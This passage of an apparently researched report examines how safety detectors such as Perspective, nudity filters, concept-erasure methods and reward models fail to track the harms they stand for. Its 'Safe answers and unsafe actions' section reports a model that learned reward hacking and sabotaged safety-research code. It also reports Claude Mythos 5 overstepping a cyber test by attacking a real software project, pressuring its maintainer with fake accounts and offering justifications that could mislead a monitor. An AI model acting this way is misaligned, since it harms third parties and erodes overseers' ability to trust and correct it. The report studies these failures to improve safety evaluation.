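| Neutral statement that names a group | Not hateful | 84.1% |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | Not hateful | 15.6% |
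| Hateful statement with a negation | Not hateful | 3.8% |

Perspective was the most accurate of the four models in the study, classifying 76.6% of the sentences correctly. This was only 7.8 percentage points better than flagging every sentence as hateful, since 68.8% of them were.

The separate tests are much more informative than the average. Perspective distinguished harmless swearing from hateful swearing, so it was doing more than matching rude words. But it flagged nearly every sentence like "No Muslim deserves to die", apparently because it reacted to the hostile phrase and not to the word that negated it. It also flagged most counterspeech, meaning replies that condemn hate. For three of the slurs, it flagged every reclaimed use, in which members of a group use the word among themselves.

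The published accuracies are for one threshold, so they don't show how much hate Perspective would have missed at a threshold that let more harmless sentences through. They also aren't error rates for a real website, since the researchers wrote the sentences and chose how many of each type to include. Röttger and colleagues add that passing a test shows only that a model lacks the weakness it tests for.

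### Five commercial services compared

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) compared Perspective with services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, sending them more than five million queries in 2024. It used four collections of labelled text, including Civil Comments and ToxiGen. Civil Comments, published by Jigsaw, contains mostly explicit abuse. The hateful texts in ToxiGen are largely machine-written and often avoid both slurs and the name of the group they attack.

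| Service | Abuse missed, Civil Comments | Harmless text flagged, Civil Comments | Hate missed, ToxiGen | Harmless text flagged, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 75.4% | 1.2% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 7.5% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.6% | 17.1% | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28.1% | 20.4% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 58.4% | 35.5% | 39.1% |

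OpenAI's miss rate of 33.2% may be a mistake, because the accuracy published alongside it implies a rate of about 54%. With that correction, every service except Google's missed more than half of the implicit hate. Google's missed less mainly because it flagged far more text overall. On ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of which were harmless, it flagged 385 out of 400.

The miss rate depends on the threshold, so the researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which does not. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means that the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

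Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three collections. Jigsaw's documentation reports 0.97 to 0.99, which is accurate for text like Jigsaw's, but a website with subtler abuse would get much worse results.

Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful text in ToxiGen because those texts scored below its threshold. Its AUC was still 0.83, meaning that the hateful text scored higher than the harmless one in 83% of pairs. A lower threshold would catch more of the hate, and the false alarm rate was only 1.2%, so there was room to lower it. Lowering the threshold would help less with a nudity detector, which gives sexualised pictures of clothed people about the same scores as ordinary photographs.

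Perspective caught 85% of the implicit hate in HateCheck, which need not contradict these results because those sentences all named the group they attacked. *Lost in Moderation* found that the services relied heavily on group names. Replacing a majority group's name with a minority's in otherwise identical sentences usually raised the scores, most of all for LGBTQIA+ people. This cue is absent from hate that doesn't name its target but present in harmless sentences that name a minority.

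Some of the apparent misses were probably correct decisions not to flag the text. Two of the researchers reread a sample of the errors from ToxiGen and one other collection. Depending on the service, they judged that 7% to 12% of the supposedly missed texts weren't hateful, and they were unsure about another 12% to 18%.

### Stigma without rudeness

Some harmful text contains very little that a toxicity classifier can detect. Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected 470 news excerpts and Reddit posts that mention conditions such as schizophrenia, autism and alcoholism for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*. Annotators with expertise in psychology judged that 87 contained stigma. Some of these treated people as dangerous or incompetent. Others were polite, such as a post by two autistic adults who feared that disabled people would be overlooked when the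 government funded support services.

The researchers ran all 470 texts through a toxicity classifier and got an AUC of 0.60. This means that when one of the 87 stigmatising texts is paired at random with one of the other 383, the stigmatising text has the higher score about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A standard approximation gives the AUC a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, so the scores probably contain some information about stigma, but too little to build a filter on.

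The classifier was Unbiased Toxic RoBERTa, from the developer of Detoxify. Perspective would probably perform about as badly, since *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found a correlation of 0.85 between its scores and Detoxify's on tweets. A hate-speech classifier did not help either, because its predictions had no significant association with stigma.

This benchmark is unusually hard. Baes and colleagues added borderline texts and texts on which AI models had disagreed, and the annotators agreed with one another only about two thirds of the time before discussing their answers. The best F1 among general-purpose language models was only 0.51, from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which flagged nearly twice as many texts as the annotators had. So the low AUC reflects the difficulty of recognising stigma as well as the choice of proxy.

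A website might not want to block all 87 texts. In 15 of them, the only stigma was what people had perceived or experienced themselves, and deleting those posts would silence people whom stigma had hurt.

### A poor instrument or a misused one

Some of these failures are faults in Perspective, and others come from using it to measure the wrong thing. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the score is wrong by Jigsaw's own definition of toxicity.

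The Hindi insult is plainly rude, so its score of 0.10 is an error. The score of 0.74 for calling someone a Tamilian, which isn't rude, is also an error, as is flagging someone who condemns hate. A low score for the post by the two autistic adults would be correct, because nothing in it is rude, but a low toxicity score isn't evidence that a text contains no stigma.

It is less clear whether implicit hate fits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a calm statement that some group is inferior is "disrespectful". The reason for the F1 of 0.33 on political incivility is also unclear. Coders could resolve this by labelling the same tweets for toxicity under Jigsaw's definition. If Perspective matched those labels well, the main fault would be the researchers' for treating toxicity as incivility.

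Perspective's defenders have a good case. Jigsaw published training data, threshold guidance and some of its own tests for bias, which is rare for a commercial service. In 2018 it reported that Perspective gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", and later ran a public competition to fix the problem. That work may have helped, since neutral sentences that name a group made up only 6% of the false alarms that *Lost in Moderation* examined for Perspective, compared with 15% to 27% for the other services. Jigsaw also advised against moderating without human review.

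Hartmann and colleagues, who are among Perspective's strongest critics, accept that its openness made its faults easier to find. The amount of criticism is therefore not evidence that Perspective was worse than closed competitors. They also cite evidence that it detected hate speech better than academic models in realistic conditions, although all of them did badly.

Some researchers who used Perspective to study harms other than toxicity acknowledged the difference. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* calls toxicity a proxy for incivility and suggests that future work measure incivility directly. Hartmann and colleagues are most critical of studies of hate speech, incivility or language model safety that use toxicity scores without mentioning the difference.

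Jigsaw encouraged researchers to use its Perspective API, but gave only one-sentence definitions of toxicity and of related scores such as "insult" and "threat", without explaining how they fit together. The labels used to test such models usually come from the same annotation scheme as the training data, so a high AUC mostly shows that the model learned to reproduce those labels, not that it measures toxicity well.

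After 31 December nobody will be able to score a new text with Perspective or check an old result. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text and proposed ten requirements for a successor. Many users may switch to Detoxify, the most popular open alternative. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. They warn in its documentation that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent.

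## Models trained, edited or filtered to satisfy a detector

A detector's error rates are measured on a fixed collection of texts or pictures. When a company uses the detector's score to decide what its model learns or what its users can get, the texts and pictures change, and the old error rates may no longer apply. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tended to break down once policymakers relied on them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

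### When coverage falls

In the invented example from the first section, 42% of 1,000 harmful images showed nudity, and the filter caught about 41% of the harm. If the share showing nudity falls to 10% and the detector is unchanged, the filter catches only about 11% of the harm (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02). A developer who retests the detector on nudity will not see this drop, because the detector still catches 95% of the images that show nudity.

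Recall alone doesn't show whether the harm has grown. Coverage could fall to 0.10 because people who wanted nude pictures switched to sexualised pictures without nudity, or because they gave up. The table gives the figures for both cases.

| | Before | People switch | People give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful images attempted | 1,000 | 1,000 | 644 |
| Attempts with nudity | 420 | 100 | 64 |
| Harmful images blocked | 411 | 113 | 72 |
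| Harmful images let through | 589 | 887 | 572 |
| Recall on harmful images with nudity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Recall on the harm | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The number of harmful images that get through rises by half if people switch (displacement) and falls slightly if they give up. Recall on harmful images is 0.11 in both cases. A company that counts only the violations it catches would see a large drop either way and might report it as a success.

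The table counts every harmful image equally. If a costume picture usually hurts the person in it less than a nude one, a filter that moves people from nude pictures to costume pictures still reduces harm.

### Selection, training and adaptation

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from the thing it stands for. These ways correspond roughly to different uses of a detector.

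The simplest way to use a detector is to select among outputs. An image service might generate four pictures for each request and show the user the one with the lowest nudity score. That picture usually shows less skin than the others, but it is also more likely to have been scored too low. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart, and a less noisy detector reduces it.

Selection also changes the mix of what gets through even if nobody's behaviour changes, as in the earlier swimwear example. Only 21 of the 589 harmful images that got through in the table's first column showed nudity.

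Training optimises the score more strongly. Each step moves the model towards outputs the detector scores as safe, and after thousands of steps the model may produce pictures unlike any the detector's makers tested. In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the relationship between score and safety that held for ordinary pictures fails for these unusual ones.

The causal variant can appear in ordinary pictures too. Nudity and abuse often occur together because some people who want to humiliate a woman make nude pictures of her. A model that learns to add underwear to such pictures lowers the detector's score without removing the humiliation.

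The adversarial variant involves people with their own goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, described a similar pattern in AI systems and called it the "nearest unblocked strategy". If a system pursues a goal and its developers forbid the method it has found, the next-best method is often a similar one that the ban doesn't cover. The idea fits people at least as well, because a user who can't get a bikini picture may still want something like it. After X restricted bikinis, Grok produced images of leotards. This would be an example if the same users had switched to leotards, but nobody has established that they did.

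A developer can partly separate these causes by sending the model the same requests before and after a change. If the outputs differ, the change to the model is responsible. This test can't detect adaptation by users, which appears only in what they ask for.

### Perspective as filter, label and judge

Researchers used Perspective to train and test many language models. Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers used Perspective's scores as labels to train classifiers and steer language models, evaluated the results on benchmarks that Perspective had labelled, and finally had Perspective grade the text that the models wrote. Google and DeepMind also reported using Perspective to remove text from training data before training.

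Using Perspective both to filter training text and to score the model's output can hide Perspective's errors. An early version scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. A filter that uses those scores removes such sentences from the training text, so the model learns to write fewer of them. Perspective then flags fewer of the model's sentences, and the model's toxicity score improves even though the model has only become worse at writing about gay men.

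The opposite error goes unnoticed in the same way. Polite hate speech gets a low score, so it stays in the training text, and if the model reproduces it, the same tool gives it a low score again. Human raters, or a detector with different faults, could expose both errors.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the loop is qualitative, so the size of its effect on any particular model is unknown. They do cite a case in which researchers rescored the toxicity results in HELM, a widely used collection of language-model tests, with a later version of Perspective. The ranking of the 37 models changed, although their outputs were the same.

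### What detoxification did in 2021

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind came close to testing this problem directly in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They optimised a model against toxicity scores and then asked people to judge the results. The model, which continued a given piece of text, had 1.4 billion parameters. It was tiny by current standards and did not follow instructions, so the numbers don't carry over to today's chatbots.

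They tried three methods, separately and together. The first removed training documents with a Perspective score above a limit, and the strictest limit, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. The second filtered the output by generating up to four continuations and returning the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The third, PPLM, steered the model's internal calculations away from toxicity as it generated text.

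The researchers generated 25 continuations of each prompt. The table shows how often Perspective scored at least one of the 25 above 0.5.

| Version of the model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with a separate classifier so that Perspective would not be used for both filtering and evaluation. The separation was incomplete because they trained that classifier on Civil Comments, a dataset from Jigsaw, which also develops Perspective. They filtered the training data with Perspective itself because it best matched the test.

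The human ratings partly support using Perspective's score as a proxy for toxicity. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per version, and the average toxicity rating fell along with Perspective's score, so optimising against the detector did make the text less toxic.

Among the continuations that still scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the detoxification became stronger. After the strongest measures, most of these continuations were false positives. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

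This pattern could arise even if the models had not learned to exploit Perspective's mistakes. Suppose a detector flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of all texts are toxic, about 9% of its flags are wrong. If an intervention cuts the toxic share to 0.5%, about 69% of its flags are wrong, even though the detector's error rates haven't changed. But a developer who keeps pushing the score down once real toxicity is this rare may mostly be removing harmless text.

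### What the lower scores cost

Welbl and colleagues also measured the model's loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. With the strictest training filter, the loss rose to about that of an unfiltered model less than a third of the size. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The filter removed most of the training data, but they saw no sign that the model had overfitted to what remained.

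Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for actresses than for actors. It also raised the loss more for texts about marginalised ethnic groups than for texts about European Americans, with the largest increase for Hispanic Americans.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that every detoxification method it tested made the model worse at predicting harmless tweets. The decline was larger for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English, and the model had already predicted the former less well before detoxification. Part of the decline probably arose because the methods learned from online comments but were tested on tweets.

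Perspective also appears to have exaggerated a difference between prompts in two dialects. After the strictest training filter, 22% of prompts in African-American English led to at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic, compared with 14% of prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively. With 100 samples in each group, those averages are too close to tell apart, and a modest difference in either direction is still possible.

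Loss can also hide this sort of damage, as Welbl and colleagues show for output filters. Suppose a filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model is then at least ε times as likely to produce that text as the original was. For a text of n tokens (words or parts of words), the loss per token can therefore rise by at most

ln(1/ε) / n

A filter that accepted only 1% of texts about actresses but every other text would be badly biased, making texts about actresses a hundred times rarer relative to the rest. But if those texts were 100 tokens long, their loss would rise by at most 0.046 from a starting value of 3.41. So a small difference in loss between groups doesn't rule out bias, although a large one is evidence of it.

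### Editing a concept out of an image model

Developers can also edit an image model, or the way it generates pictures, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept such as nudity. This is called concept erasure.

One argument for erasing concepts from a model is that filtering requests by their wording works badly. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Perspective to score four sets of requests. Every request in the set from the message board 4chan scored above 0.8, but that set produced the smallest share of unsafe pictures, 23%. Many of its requests were opinions that described little to draw.

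The models in question, called diffusion models, start from random noise and remove some of it at each step. At every step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the user's request (ε_c) and once without it (ε₀), and exaggerates the difference between the two by a factor w:

ε̃ = ε₀ + w(ε_c − ε₀)

Some erasure methods use the same technique in reverse. They calculate the direction in which a word like "nudity" would push the picture and push the other way, without changing the model's parameters. Other methods change the parameters, for example so that the model treats "nudity" like an empty request or associates it with pictures of something harmless.

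Chen and colleagues applied 13 methods to an early version of Stable Diffusion. Their main measure of success was the erasure proportion:

EP = (N₀ − N) / N₀

N₀ is the number of pictures from the original model that a classifier labels unsafe, and N is the number after erasure. The classifier was a vision-language model that checked each picture for the items on a list, including "nudity" and "seductive". The erasure methods that needed only words to define their target used the same list. For those methods, neither the edit nor the test would cover a form of harm that wasn't on the list.

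The erasure proportion has the same coverage problem. In the example where people switched to clothed pictures, the filter flagged 411 of the 1,000 harmful images before the switch and 113 after. If an edit to a model had caused the same shift, the same detector would give an erasure proportion of 72%, even though the model would still be producing 1,000 harmful images.

### Which classifier counts the remaining images

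Chen and colleagues chose their classifier by comparing the results of several with the judgements of three experts. On horror, one of the three themes they studied, it found 95% of the pictures the experts labelled positive. CLIP found 48%, and a classifier called MHSC found 16%.

A classifier that misses subtle cases may well overstate how much a method has erased, because the unsafe pictures that remain after the edit are likely to show the concept less obviously. Low recall does not distort the erasure proportion if the classifier finds the same share of the unsafe pictures before and after the edit, because that share cancels out.

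The researchers used NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, to compare how much each method reduced the exposure of breasts, genitals and buttocks with how much it reduced the exposure of feet, armpits and bellies. They treated the second reduction as a side effect. *AEGIS* counts all of these body parts as unsafe, so a method that removed bare feet would look worse in the researchers' comparison and better in *AEGIS*.

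One method, SalUn, reduced harmless body parts more than sexual ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its training on unsafe pictures, from which it may have learned to associate the whole human body with nudity.

### What erasure does to ordinary pictures

To measure the side effects, Chen and colleagues gave the edited models 10,000 ordinary captions. They scored the resulting pictures by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares their statistics with those of real pictures and is lower for better pictures. The table shows six of the methods. SLD and the negative prompt steer the picture as it forms, and the other three change the model's parameters.

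| Method | Unsafe pictures erased | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| SLD, maximum strength | 91.8% | 33.4 |
| Negative prompt | 71.7% | 26.3 |
| SalUn | 64.0% | 24.7 |
| SLD, medium strength | 58.4% | 24.0 |
| MACE | 33.5% | 51.2 |
| ESD-u | 5.4% | 17.8 |

Within one method, SLD, stronger erasure produced worse pictures that matched their captions less well. The trade-off between erasure and picture quality is less consistent across methods. MACE had the worst picture quality of all but erased only a third of the unsafe pictures.

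The ranking depends heavily on the set-up, and also on the kind of request. ESD-u's 5.4% comes from a test in which it had to erase nudity, violence and horror together. When it had only the word "nudity" to erase, it removed 72% of the nude pictures on the largest set of requests. The negative prompt scored 72% overall but 34% on requests designed to defeat erasure, while MACE scored 34% overall and 85% on those requests.

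Chen and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had filtered its training pictures with an NSFW classifier. It produced only 4% fewer nude pictures than the older model, and 2% fewer unsafe pictures overall. The two versions differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, but it fits the finding in *No Safe Dose* that filtering training data doesn't guarantee a safe model.

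### Reward models that favour sexualised pictures

Optimising an image model for a score that was not designed to measure safety can also increase sexualisation. Developers often improve image models with a reward model, a network that predicts how much people will like a picture. One such reward model, PickScore, was trained on the choices of anonymous web users, who typed in requests and picked the image they preferred.

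Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied what happens to pictures of people when a computer pushes such a score upwards. They asked for full-body photographs of women and men, many of them doing everyday things such as holding a book or riding a bike. They left the image model unchanged and adjusted the random noise from which each picture starts. If G turns the noise ε and the request p into a picture, and R is the reward model, the method looks for

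ε* = argmax R(G(ε, p), p)

and takes 100 small steps towards a higher score.

They measured sexualisation in two ways. One was Freepik's NSFW classifier, which sorts pictures into four levels, and they counted everything above the lowest level as NSFW. The other was skin exposure, the share of the visible person that consists of bare skin below the face:

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothing + hair)

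Each term is an area in pixels. The face appears only in the denominator, so that a close-up portrait doesn't count as highly exposed.

PickScore had the largest effect. Optimising for it raised the NSFW rate by an average of 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men. Skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Some pictures changed from ordinary clothing to nudity or sexualised poses, although the requests mentioned neither.

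Skin exposure is a crude measure of sexualisation, as Abdel Magid and colleagues recognise. A swimmer can score higher than a clothed woman in a sexual pose. The study partly avoids this problem by comparing pictures made from the same request before and after optimisation. A request set on a beach may produce more bare skin in both pictures, but the setting alone doesn't explain an increase from one to the other.

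The NSFW classifier could also be more sensitive to women's bodies, as LAION's detector was in Leu and colleagues' audit. That might explain part of the gap between 19 and 7 points, but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the skin measure uses a different program and shows a similar gap.

The experiment shows the direction in which PickScore changes a picture, but a model trained on the same score might change by a different amount. The experiment also did not test the obvious remedy of adding a penalty for nudity. Such a penalty would probably reduce the bare skin, but it might do little about the sexualised poses, because PickScore could still reward them and a nudity detector would not penalise them.

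The reward models had other biases too. Abdel Magid and colleagues started with pictures of people of different races and used requests that named an occupation but no race. Optimising for a reward model called HPS turned 89% of the pictures classified as non-white into pictures classified as white. Optimising for another, ImageReward, did so for 76%. The researchers inferred race from CLIP embeddings, and HPS is a modified version of CLIP, so some of the change for HPS may reflect how CLIP represents the pictures rather than how they look to people.

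### Safe answers and unsafe actions

Language models can also do well on a safety test and behave badly outside it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an example in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to, such as sabotaging code meant for safety research.

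The researchers then applied standard safety training, which rewards good responses to chat-style requests. Afterwards, the model behaved well on chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to carry out a job.

This closely resembles a filter with low coverage. The chat-style tests correctly measured the model's behaviour in chats, just as a nudity detector can correctly measure nudity, but they left out the setting where the misconduct continued. Safety training on a wider range of situations helped, as one would expect if coverage was the problem. Unlike a filter, which blocks some of a model's output without changing the model, this training changed how the model behaved in chats.

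The second example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people unconnected to the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). No real-world harm resulted.

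The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber misuse safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. The model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. The model often attacked even when, asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

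This incident differs from the case of a narrow output filter. A nudity detector lacks the information needed to recognise a costume picture as abuse, whereas Mythos 5 could often recognise the harm when asked about it. The relevant safeguards were off, so the incident isn't evidence that a filter failed. The investigation also doesn't show that Anthropic had trained the model to give safe answers at the expense of safe conduct, which would be needed to call this a case of Goodhart's law.

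The resemblance is that a tester might use the model's answers as a proxy for its conduct. Someone who only asked the model whether such attacks were harmful would often have got the right answer, and might have taken it as evidence that the model would not carry one out, although in this case the answers were a poor guide to its conduct.

Reading the model's reasoning might not have solved this. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently concluded that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications. A monitor who accepted those justifications might have dismissed the attack as harmless. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

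## Testing whether a safety signal tracks the harm

A company can test a nudity detector on a million labelled nudes without learning anything about abuse that involves no nudity. To find out how well a filter's score tracks a harm, testers need a definition of the harm, cases people have labelled using that definition, other measures to compare the score with, and pairs of cases that differ in one respect. The order matters because a mistake in the definition carries over into every later step.

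### Defining and labelling the harm

The definition of the harm should not mention anything the detector measures. For example, a test of a nudity detector could define the harm as "a sexualised depiction of a real person without consent". If the test instead defined it as "a picture showing breasts or genitals", the detector could do well without preventing any abuse.

Annotators then use the definition to label a sample of cases, without seeing the detector's scores. They need the information the definition calls for, which for NSII includes the original photograph, the user's request and whatever the service knows about consent. They also need a way to record that they can't tell. Fontana and colleagues, for example, could not determine from a conversation whether the person pictured had consented. If annotators must answer yes or no in such cases, they can only guess, and those guesses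 can't later be distinguished from other labels.

The sample has to include cases the detector did not flag, because labelling only the flagged cases shows the detector's precision but not how many harmful cases it misses.

### Comparing the score with other measures

A score that tracks a harm should agree with other evidence of the same harm and depend little on irrelevant features. Psychologists call these properties convergent and discriminant validity. For an NSII detector, convergent evidence could come from removal requests signed by the people pictured. To test discriminant validity, one could run the detector on ordinary photographs and check whether its score depends on who is in them. LAION's detector failed such a check in the audit described earlier, where it flagged photographs of women far more often than those of men.

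A weak correlation between two measures of harm can be hard to interpret. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. The estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues conclude that the two measures complement each other, because people don't report much of the harmful content they see. That is plausible, but the weak correlation could also mean that users object to things the written rules leave out. Reading a sample of the reports would help separate these explanations.

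### When a verdict should stay and when it should move

Paired cases give a more direct test. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a paired-case test for AI judges, which are language models that grade text. The test works for any system that gives verdicts, including a filter.

Take a case x, edit it to get Tx, and compare the judge's verdicts, J(x) and J(Tx). Some edits leave the construct unchanged, so the verdict should stay the same. Others change the construct enough that the correct verdict is different. The test gives two numbers:

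S = probability that J(x) = J(Tx), over edits that leave the construct unchanged

R = probability that J(x) ≠ J(Tx), over edits that change the construct

Chen and colleagues call S "invariance" and R "construct sensitivity". A good judge scores high on both. A filter that allows everything has S = 1 and R = 0 because its verdict never changes, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1.

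S and R can take any pair of values, because they are measured on separate sets of edits. A judge that keeps its verdict with probability s after an edit of the first kind, and changes it with probability r after an edit of the second, has S = s and R = r. A developer could therefore make a filter perfectly stable under resizing, compression and brightening without making it any better at recognising abuse. Averaging the two numbers doesn't help, because a filter that allows everything and a filter that always reverses its verdict both average 0.5.

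Chen and colleagues measured both numbers for seven judges that assess whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened a claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins, and others removed a hedge such as "may". Edits that should not matter changed the formatting, word order or formality.

Three human annotators labelled 478 pairs by whether the edit changed the claim, without knowing which sentence was the original. The researchers kept 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 that did not. The annotators also caught a mistake that a model might have missed. In an early batch, a model had padded sentences with phrases meant to be empty, such as "as is well known". For about two thirds of 46 such edits, most annotators thought the padding changed the claim, since "as is well known" adds the claim that people already accept the point.

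The judges kept their verdicts after nearly all the edits that should not matter (mean S = 0.945), but changed them after only about a third of the edits that should (mean R = 0.319). R ranged from 0.093 to 0.561 across the seven judges. S is high partly because the researchers set each judge's cut-off so that S was at least 0.90, which made the judges easier to compare.

All seven were small or inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger ones may do better. The task was also very different from image safety. The result shows that a stable judge can be insensitive, but it doesn't indicate what R would be for any particular filter.

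The average also combines kinds of edit that the judges noticed at different rates. They noticed 45% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but only 21% of those that removed a hedge. R therefore depends on which edits the testers include.

### Four pairs for a nudity filter

The table applies this test to a filter meant to block non-consensual sexualised depictions of real people. In this example, the filter uses a perfect nudity detector that checks only the finished picture.

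| Pair | Should the verdict change? | Does the nudity score change? |
|---|---|---|
| The same sexual self-portrait, posted with and without the woman's consent | Yes | No |
| A medical photograph and a sexual picture of the same patient, with equal bare skin, both posted without consent | Yes | No |
| An ordinary photograph of a colleague, and the costume picture made from it without her consent | Yes | No |
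| Two sexual edits of one photograph, both without consent, one nude and one in underwear | No | Yes |

The detector gets all four pairs wrong, with R = 0 on the first three and S = 0 on the last. Its maker could still report high scores by choosing other edits. Brightening or compressing a picture barely changes how much nudity it shows, so S would be close to 1. R would also be close to 1 if every edit that changed the construct turned a clothed person into a nude one. Chen and colleagues therefore require anyone who reports S and R to name the edits they used.

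In the second pair, posting the medical photograph would also wrong the patient. A service might reasonably block both pictures, but it would then be enforcing a privacy rule as well as a sexualisation rule, and should test the two separately.

A classifier that sees only the picture cannot pass the first pair, so testers who want to include consent have to attach the same picture to two different records. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) similarly combines one image with two requests that differ by a single word. The image and both requests are harmless on their own, but only one of the two combinations is safe.

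R also counts pairs in which the verdict changes in the wrong direction, such as when the filter allows the non-consensual post and blocks the consensual one. Testers should therefore also report how often both verdicts in a pair are right.

In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) built 1,510 pairs of pictures to test vision-language models. They started with unsafe pictures, had a language model write an instruction for removing whatever made each one unsafe, and gave the instruction to an image editor. Another model then answered yes-or-no questions to check that the right thing, and nothing else, had changed. That check rejected 72% of the edits, and people rejected 23% of the rest.

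The researchers gave eight models the written policy and asked whether each picture broke it. None exceeded 76% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. All eight were less accurate on these pictures than on ordinary ones from the same source, usually by two to five percentage points. The most common mistake was to call both pictures in a pair safe.

The published figures let us bound R for these models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, flagged 39% of the unsafe pictures, and its precision implies that it flagged about 13% of the safe ones. It must therefore have given the two pictures different verdicts in 26% to 52% of pairs. Newer models may well do better.

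The pairs probably favour harms that come from a visible object, such as a weapon, because an editor can remove an object cleanly. Editing a picture can't change whether there was consent, so Helbling and colleagues' method could not produce the first pair in the table.

### Looking for misses among unflagged cases

Pairs show what kinds of harm a detector misses. To find out how much it misses in practice, testers need people to label a random sample of the cases it did not flag.

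Fontana and colleagues used Qwen3.5 to screen 50,041 conversations. It flagged 2,643, of which a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, a precision of 58%. To check the model on a small sample, three of the researchers labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations and took the majority vote. They report a recall of 0.985 for recognising that a user had asked for NSII and 0.983 for recognising that Grok had complied.

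Those figures are consistent with one missed conversation for each label. For example, if 58 of the 100 flagged conversations were truly positive and one unflagged conversation was too, recall in the sample would be 58/59, or 0.983. A count of 58 in 100 also matches the precision from the full review.

As the first section noted, recall in the full collection is probably lower, because unflagged conversations are much commoner there. Each flagged conversation in the sample stands for about 26 others like it, and each unflagged one stands for 474. If one of the 100 unflagged conversations was a missed case, the best estimate is that the 47,398 unflagged conversations contained about 474 missed cases. Recall would then be

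1,526 / (1,526 + 474) = 0.76

One miss in 100 cases is too little data to estimate the miss rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

| | Unflagged cases missed | Recall | NSII as a share of all 50,041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | 12 | 99% | 3.1% |
| Best estimate | 474 | 76% | 4.0% |
| Upper end of the interval | about 2,580 | 37% | 8.2% |

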